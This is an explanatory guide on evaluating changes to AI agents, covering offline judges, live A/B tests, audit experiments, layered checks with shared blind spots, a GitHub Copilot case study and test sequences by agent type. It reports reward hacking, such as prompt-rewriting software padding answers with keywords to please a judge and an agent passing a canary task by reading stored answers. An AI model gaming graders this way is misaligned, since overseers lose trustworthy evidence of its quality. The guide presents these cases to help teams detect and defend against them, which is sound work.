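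Separating changes by type makes the shortage of data worse. A company with 200 past changes spread evenly over four types has only 50 of each. The Upworthy analysis had between 9 and 27 headline changes of each type, too few to confirm or rule out a link for any of them. With so little data, it is safer to keep running the live tests.

### Checking the changes that skipped the test

Once a team starts using the rule, it stops collecting live results for the changes it ships or kills, so its only new evidence comes from A/B tests of the changes in the middle. Offline scores could stop predicting live results among the highest-scoring changes, and the results of the remaining tests might look almost the same as before.

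Engineers working on a support agent, for example, could easily learn what the judge scores highly and start making changes to match, such as having the agent end every reply with a neat summary of how it solved the problem. The offline scores would keep rising, but customers would get no more help. Because the changes score above the threshold, the company would ship them without a live test.

Schultzberg simulated a version of this problem with 150 proposed changes per round. From the seventh round on, further offline gains beyond 2 points lowered the live metric. The simulated team kept shipping about 19 changes per round, and 31% of them failed to help, three times the promised limit. Monitoring the A/B tests that the team still ran detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

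The remedy is to choose some shipped changes at random and A/B test them anyway. These *audit experiments* can use a small holdout group, so they don't delay the release. The team then compares the average live effect with the rule's prediction, which is a gain of 0.38 points in the main example. The choice has to be random because engineers might otherwise audit only the changes they were already worried about.

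When the simulated team audited 40% of the changes it shipped, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four rounds after the problem began. The team then went back to testing every change. The number of unhelpful changes shipped after the breakdown fell from 59 to 23 per simulation.

Small control groups make individual audits slow. If the hypothetical company kept 5% of its conversations on the old version, it would need about eight months to measure one change with a standard error of 0.3 points. The team can learn sooner by combining results from many audits, but a company that ships only a few changes a year will have few to combine.

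Audits also add back some of the live tests that the rule avoids. In the main example, the rule settles about 20% of changes without a live test. Auditing 40% of the shipped changes would lower that to about 14%, although most users would still get the audited changes without a wait.

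## Combining the layers and acting when they disagree

Teams can settle only a minority of release decisions with offline scores, so most changes need several kinds of evidence. A team has to decide which tests to run first, and what to do when the judges prefer the new version but customers don't. Advice usually uses one of two models. In the funnel model, cheap tests remove weak candidates before expensive tests begin. In the Swiss cheese model, each test is a layer that catches some of the faults the others miss.

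### The funnel

Schultzberg and Ottens build their funnel from conditions that every successful change must meet. A change that fails one goes straight back to design, so the team looks for conditions it can check early and with little effort.

One of their checks for search results also works for support agents. Suppose the company replays 3,000 past conversations, and the new version handles 300 of them differently. If the old version had already resolved 290 of them, the change can add at most 10 resolutions, or about 0.3 percentage points, and it puts 290 at risk. The company can drop or redesign the change without a live test.

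Screening matters most when live tests are scarce. If each test takes nine weeks and the company runs them one after another, it can finish five a year. Suppose it has 40 ideas, six of which would help customers. Five ideas chosen at random would include 0.75 good ones on average. If an offline screen passes 80% of the good ideas and 30% of the others, about 15 ideas remain, nearly five of them good. Five chosen at random from those would include 1.6 good ones on average.

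The screen also rejects about one good idea, and the company won't find out which, because that idea never reaches a live test. Adding more checks increases this loss. If three checks each wrongly reject 10% of good changes, independently of one another, together they reject 27%. The company can estimate the loss by occasionally running a live test on a randomly chosen change that was rejected but is harmless.

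### The Swiss cheese model

In the Swiss cheese model, associated with the psychologist James Reason, each protection against accidents is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Anthropic applies this model to agents, with automated tests, A/B tests, monitoring and human review as the slices.

If the layers fail independently, three layers that each miss 20% of faults together miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or eight faults in 1,000.

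Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 faults are invisible to all three layers. Each layer still misses 200 faults overall, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. If those misses are independent, about 1.2 of the 900 faults (900 × (1/9)³) also get past all three layers. The total is about 101 faults, or 10.1%, more than twelve times as many as before. Each layer misses 20% of faults in both cases, so a team that measures each layer separately can't tell which case it is in.

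| Layers | Faults missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 8 |
| Three layers with a shared blind spot | 101 |
| The same three, plus a similar fourth layer with the same blind spot | 100 |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth layer that misses half of all faults | 51 |

The last row shows that a mediocre test can be worth more than a good one if it fails in different situations from the other tests. Dung and Mai (2025) likewise argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often prioritise an AI safety method that fails in different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails alongside them.

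To look for shared blind spots, the company can plant 50 faults in a copy of its agent and count how many get past every layer. This probably underestimates the blind spots, because somebody had to think of each planted fault. Faults that reached customers are better evidence. For each one, the team can list the layers that had a chance to catch it and ask why none did.

### Which layers share blind spots

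Layers that rely on the same information can all miss the same fault. If an agent writes "Your refund is on its way" but no refund exists, a judge, a human grader and the customer may all be satisfied because they read only the message. A database query would catch the error.

Using several judges helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one pair on average.

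Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be defensible, and judges may overlap less on a narrow question about a support conversation. Disagreement between judges is still a good reason to look at a conversation, as at Fin, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

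The problem is worse when a team uses the same judge to improve an agent and to evaluate it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes software that kept rewriting an agent's prompt to get a higher score from a judge. Certain keywords raised the score, so the software made the agent put a standard paragraph full of them into every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

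*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) examines a possible defence in which the judge solves the task before reading the agent's answer and accepts only answers that match its own. This gives the judge an independent answer to compare against, but if that answer is wrong, the agent learns the same mistake and gets excellent scores for it.

Shared blind spots can also come from using one model at several stages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same kind of model writes software, defends it and tests it, the tests may never cover flaws that the model didn't recognise when writing the software. The argument is mostly theoretical. A coding team can reduce the risk by having a person write some of the tests from the specification, without looking at the code.

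Wahi recommends keeping a *frozen holdout*, a set of tasks that the team fixes in advance and never shows to the software that improves the agent. Wahi also recommends letting mechanical checks overrule a judge's approval, but never letting a judge overrule the checks. Over about fifty rounds of prompt changes, Wahi's mechanical checks and re-tests led to 13 rejections or reversals. In one case, a new prompt had cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

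The third defence is a *canary case*, a task that an agent can pass only by cheating. Wahi found the idea by accident when a faulty task required an agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation. An agent that had found the stored answers passed all 47 tasks in the suite, including that one. Without access to them, the same agent passed 68.1%. Wahi's account is good evidence that such failures happen, but it covers one company's work, with at most 100 tasks per suite, so it can't show how common they are.

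### How Microsoft chose a model for Copilot

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, which Microsoft published in November 2026, shows which problems different layers caught in a real project. The model reads a programmer's recent edits and suggests the next ones, at the cursor or elsewhere in the code. It is simpler than a full agent because it doesn't call tools or act on its own, and the programmer can accept or dismiss each suggestion.

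Copilot previously used three models, one to complete text at the cursor, one for edits nearby and one for edits further away. Microsoft first merged the two editing models, then added completion to the merged model. By the end of the first phase, each new candidate went through four stages:

1. *A 19-case screen.* Microsoft saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps, and a judge compared its suggestions with good and bad examples. Around promising copies, Microsoft sometimes tested every ten steps.

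2. *Four larger benchmarks.* These covered simulated editing sessions, code completion checked by unit tests, the kinds of suggestion the model made, and a judge's predictions based on programmers' recorded reactions.

3. *Internal use.* Microsoft's staff tried the surviving candidates in the editor, alongside larger human evaluations.

4. *Live A/B tests.* A small share of users got the candidate or the existing system at random, usually for at least a week.

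Internal use caught faults that the other layers had missed. In the second round of A/B tests, before the 19-case screen existed, two candidates met Microsoft's standards on both the benchmarks and the live metrics. Staff then tested them further and found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put insertions in the wrong place. For example, a programmer might add a password field after the email field in one part of a program, and the model would put it before the email field in another.

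Microsoft doesn't explain why the live metrics missed this. Some programmers may have accepted the suggestion and moved the line themselves, which would still count as an acceptance. Microsoft created the 19-case screen to catch such failures early. Scores on the screen aren't independent evidence of quality, though, because Microsoft used them to choose which copies to keep.

In the second phase, the live tests caught what the benchmarks had missed. The final model completed multi-line gaps in code correctly 82.3% of the time, up from 75.9%, and its scores on simulated sessions held steady or rose. Yet when Microsoft put the model into the existing editor, programmers kept 13.27% fewer suggested characters after 30 seconds. They also dismissed 12.24% more suggestions. Microsoft then tested the same model with four changes to the editor:

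| Live measure | New model only | New model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed suggestions | +12.24% (± 12.20) | −10.06% (± 9.85) |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | −13.27% (± 7.45) | −3.25% (± 5.67) |
| Characters kept after 5 minutes | −11.56% (± 7.83) | −2.42% (± 6.00) |
| Accepted suggestions | +2.92% (± 7.50) | +4.43% (± 7.41) |
| Time until a suggestion appears | −10.82% (± 1.59) | −11.00% (± 1.12) |

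One editor change probably accounts for the drop in dismissals. The editor had sometimes repeated a suggestion in a different form after the programmer ignored it. Stopping this cut dismissals by 22.40% in a comparison that used the same model in both arms. An offline test of the model alone could not have found this improvement. The 22.40% cut and the 10.06% fall in the table together imply that dismissals would have been about 16% higher than with the old system if Microsoft had made only the other three editor changes.

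### Different baselines and too many comparisons

Copilot's benchmarks and live results conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft measured them against different baselines. Offline, it compared the new model with the merged editing model alone. In the live tests, the control group had both the merged editing model and the separate completion model.

The offline baseline was much weaker. When Microsoft earlier removed the completion model from the live system without further training, programmers accepted 22.45% fewer suggestions. The new model could therefore be better than the merged editing model alone but worse than the pair. Running the pair through the benchmarks might have revealed the problem before the live test.

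The live results also need some caution. Microsoft reported 12 metrics per experiment and tried 24 candidates over the two phases, without adjusting the p-values. A Bonferroni correction for the 12 metrics lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. The 10.06% fall in dismissals (p = 0.045) doesn't pass, as Microsoft acknowledges, and neither does the earlier 12.24% rise (p = 0.049). The 13.27% fall in retained characters (p = 0.0005) and the gains in speed do pass. Microsoft also took its published results from the same experiments it used to choose the winners, which tends to exaggerate the benefits.

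Some of the layers overlapped. A judge filtered the training data, helped set the training rewards and scored some of the benchmarks. Microsoft also adjusted the training grader using the same recorded reactions that it used in one benchmark. A fault the judge couldn't detect could therefore have passed through both training and testing. The unit tests and live metrics didn't depend on the judge, so they gave more independent evidence.

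### Offline up, live flat

Before explaining any disagreement, a team should check that both results used the same version, settings and baseline. It should also agree on a default decision before the results arrive, so that nobody can pick the more favourable result.

Suppose the hypothetical company's new version gains five points offline, but the resolution rate doesn't clearly change in the live test. The test may have been too small. An interval from −1.0 to +1.2 points still includes the one-point gain the company hoped for.

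The change may also affect too few customers to show up in the average. If only 10% of customers have earlier messages for the new version to read, and their resolution rate rises by four points, the overall rate rises by 0.4 points. Detecting that would take about 210,000 conversations per arm. Schultzberg and Ottens describe analysing only the users whom a change could affect. The company would then need 2,100 conversations with such customers per arm, or about 21,000 conversations per arm in total. It has to define this group by something that was true before the agent replied, or the two arms may no longer be comparable. Releasing the change to everyone would still raise the overall rate by only 0.4 points.

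If the test was large enough, the next step is to read transcripts from both arms. If the new version still asks for order numbers it already has, the team may have implemented the idea incorrectly, and it deserves another attempt. If the agent has stopped asking but customers still need a human, the offline score probably measures something that has little effect on the resolution rate. Spotify suggests running the judges on conversations from the A/B test, which would show whether the offline gain also appears with real customers.

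By default, the company should keep the old version and improve either the idea or the offline test. It could still release a new version that is cheaper or faster if the live interval rules out any loss that would matter.

### Offline flat, live up

The offline tests may have missed a real improvement because the old version already passed nearly every task, or because the suite lacked the kind of task that would show it, as at Qodo. The improvement may also come from something outside the model, such as Copilot's editor changes. Or there may be no real improvement, and the resolution rate rose because more customers gave up.

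The company should check the traffic split and then look at confirmed resolutions, repeat contacts and satisfaction. If confirmed resolutions rise and repeat contacts don't, customers are probably getting more help.

If the A/B test shows a gain but offline scores are flat, the team should ship by default, provided the test reached its planned size and every guardrail passed. A clear drop in the regression suite is a reason to block the release. If the gain comes from a small test or one that stopped early, the team should repeat the test before shipping. Either way, reading about 50 conversations from each arm may show what the new version does better, and the team can turn those examples into new offline tasks.

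### Live up, but judges or experts are worried

OpenAI faced this conflict before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and followed the live metrics. Fin has sometimes followed its judges instead. But some of Fin's judges have proved too harsh, so a judge's warning is a reason to investigate before deciding.

A vague worry is hard to weigh against a precise metric, so the team can ask the people who are worried for ten conversations that show the problem and use them to write a pass/fail question. Experts then answer that question for random conversations from both arms, without knowing which version each came from. Suppose the worry is that clumsy handovers to human staff have doubled, from 10% of conversations to 20%. About 200 conversations per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and a few experts could grade them in a couple of days.

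Meanwhile, the new version should stay at its current share of traffic, or go back to zero if the suspected harm is serious. If the experts confirm the problem, the team should fix it before release, even though the primary metric improved. If the judges flag a problem but the experts find none, the team should correct the judges. If nobody can find the problem by an agreed deadline, the team can ship and keep tracking the new question as a guardrail. Somebody who didn't build the new version should make the final decision.

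### Everything up, but one severe failure

Suppose the new version scores better on every metric, but in one of 30,000 conversations it gives a customer's address to a stranger. Averages aren't enough to decide whether to release it, because a slightly higher resolution rate doesn't help the person whose address leaked.

The company should stop the rollout and read the transcript. It may show that the agent skipped the identity check, that the check itself failed, that the failure came from a deliberate attack, or that the grader flagged the conversation by mistake. Engineers can then restore the same starting conditions in a test environment and run each version 100 times. If the failure never recurs in those runs, it could still happen in up to about 3% of similar situations. Engineers should also search past conversations for similar cases.

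The old version may have the same fault, in which case returning to it protects nobody and the company has to restrict both versions. A fix in code is usually safer than another instruction in the prompt. For example, the address lookup could return nothing until the identity check has succeeded, whatever the agent writes. The company should resume the rollout only after the fix passes the recreated case and several variations, and then add all of them to the regression suite.

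A severe failure doesn't always have to end the project. If the agent sent one customer an absurd but harmless reply, the company could treat it as an ordinary bug. Other failures, such as paying the wrong person or revealing private data, are unacceptable, and listing them before the test makes it harder to downgrade one to an ordinary bug afterwards.

### Sequences for different agents

The right order of tests depends on how much traffic an agent gets and whether anyone can undo its mistakes.

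| Step | High-traffic support agent | Low-traffic internal agent | Agent with irreversible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regression suite on every change | Regression suite and a few dozen real tasks | Limits in code that the agent can't override |
| 2 | Backtest, with people reading a sample before judges grade the rest | Replay of recent requests, graded by a colleague who knows the work | Tasks in a test copy that tempt the agent to break the limits |
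| 3 | Hidden run, then 1% of traffic | Blind choice between drafts from both versions | Shadow run in which the agent only proposes actions |
| 4 | A/B test in whole weeks | Two weeks of use by volunteers | Human approval of every action |
| 5 | Gradual release, monitoring and a small holdout | Release to everyone, with the old version still available | Independent action only when the amount is small and someone can still cancel |

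Fin puts every change to its support agent, even a one-line prompt edit, through a backtest, an A/B test and a monitored rollout. It adds any new kind of failure it finds during monitoring to the next backtest. A company that can finish only five sensitive A/B tests a year has to be more selective. It could reserve them for new models, memory and other changes that affect many conversations, and roll out small wording fixes gradually after a backtest. Anthropic also recommends A/B tests for significant changes, once there is enough traffic.

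For an internal agent, even a large improvement can take too long to detect in an A/B test. Suppose an agent drafts answers to employees' questions about expenses and gets 30 requests a week. If it answers 70% correctly, an A/B test would need about 22 weeks to detect a ten-point difference. Instead, both versions of the agent can draft an answer to each request, and the colleague who handles it picks the better one without knowing which version wrote it. After two weeks and 60 requests, a preference of 40 to 20 would be fairly convincing, because if the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

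Schultzberg and Ottens describe a similar method for search, called *interleaving*, which mixes results from two systems in one list. They warn that it measures only which system users prefer. A colleague may also prefer a well-written answer that misstates the expense policy, so somebody who knows the policy should check a sample of the answers. If the agent can change records, both versions should work on test copies of the records until the colleague has chosen one. Volunteers can then use the new version for their ordinary work and report problems directly to the engineers, as Microsoft's staff did with Copilot.

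If an agent's mistakes can't be undone, the first layer should limit what the agent can do. Suppose an agent pays 200 supplier invoices a day. Code can restrict it to bank accounts already on file and to the amount on a matching purchase order. The agent then proposes payments for a person to approve, and the company deliberately adds a few wrong ones to check that reviewers are paying attention.

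After 15 days, the agent might have proposed 3,000 payments without an error. Its true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or one wrong payment every five days. The company could let it make only payments under $100 at first and hold each one for 24 hours, so an employee has time to cancel it. Larger payments would still need approval. If the company later changes the model, the agent should go back to proposing every payment, because the error-free record applies only to the old version.
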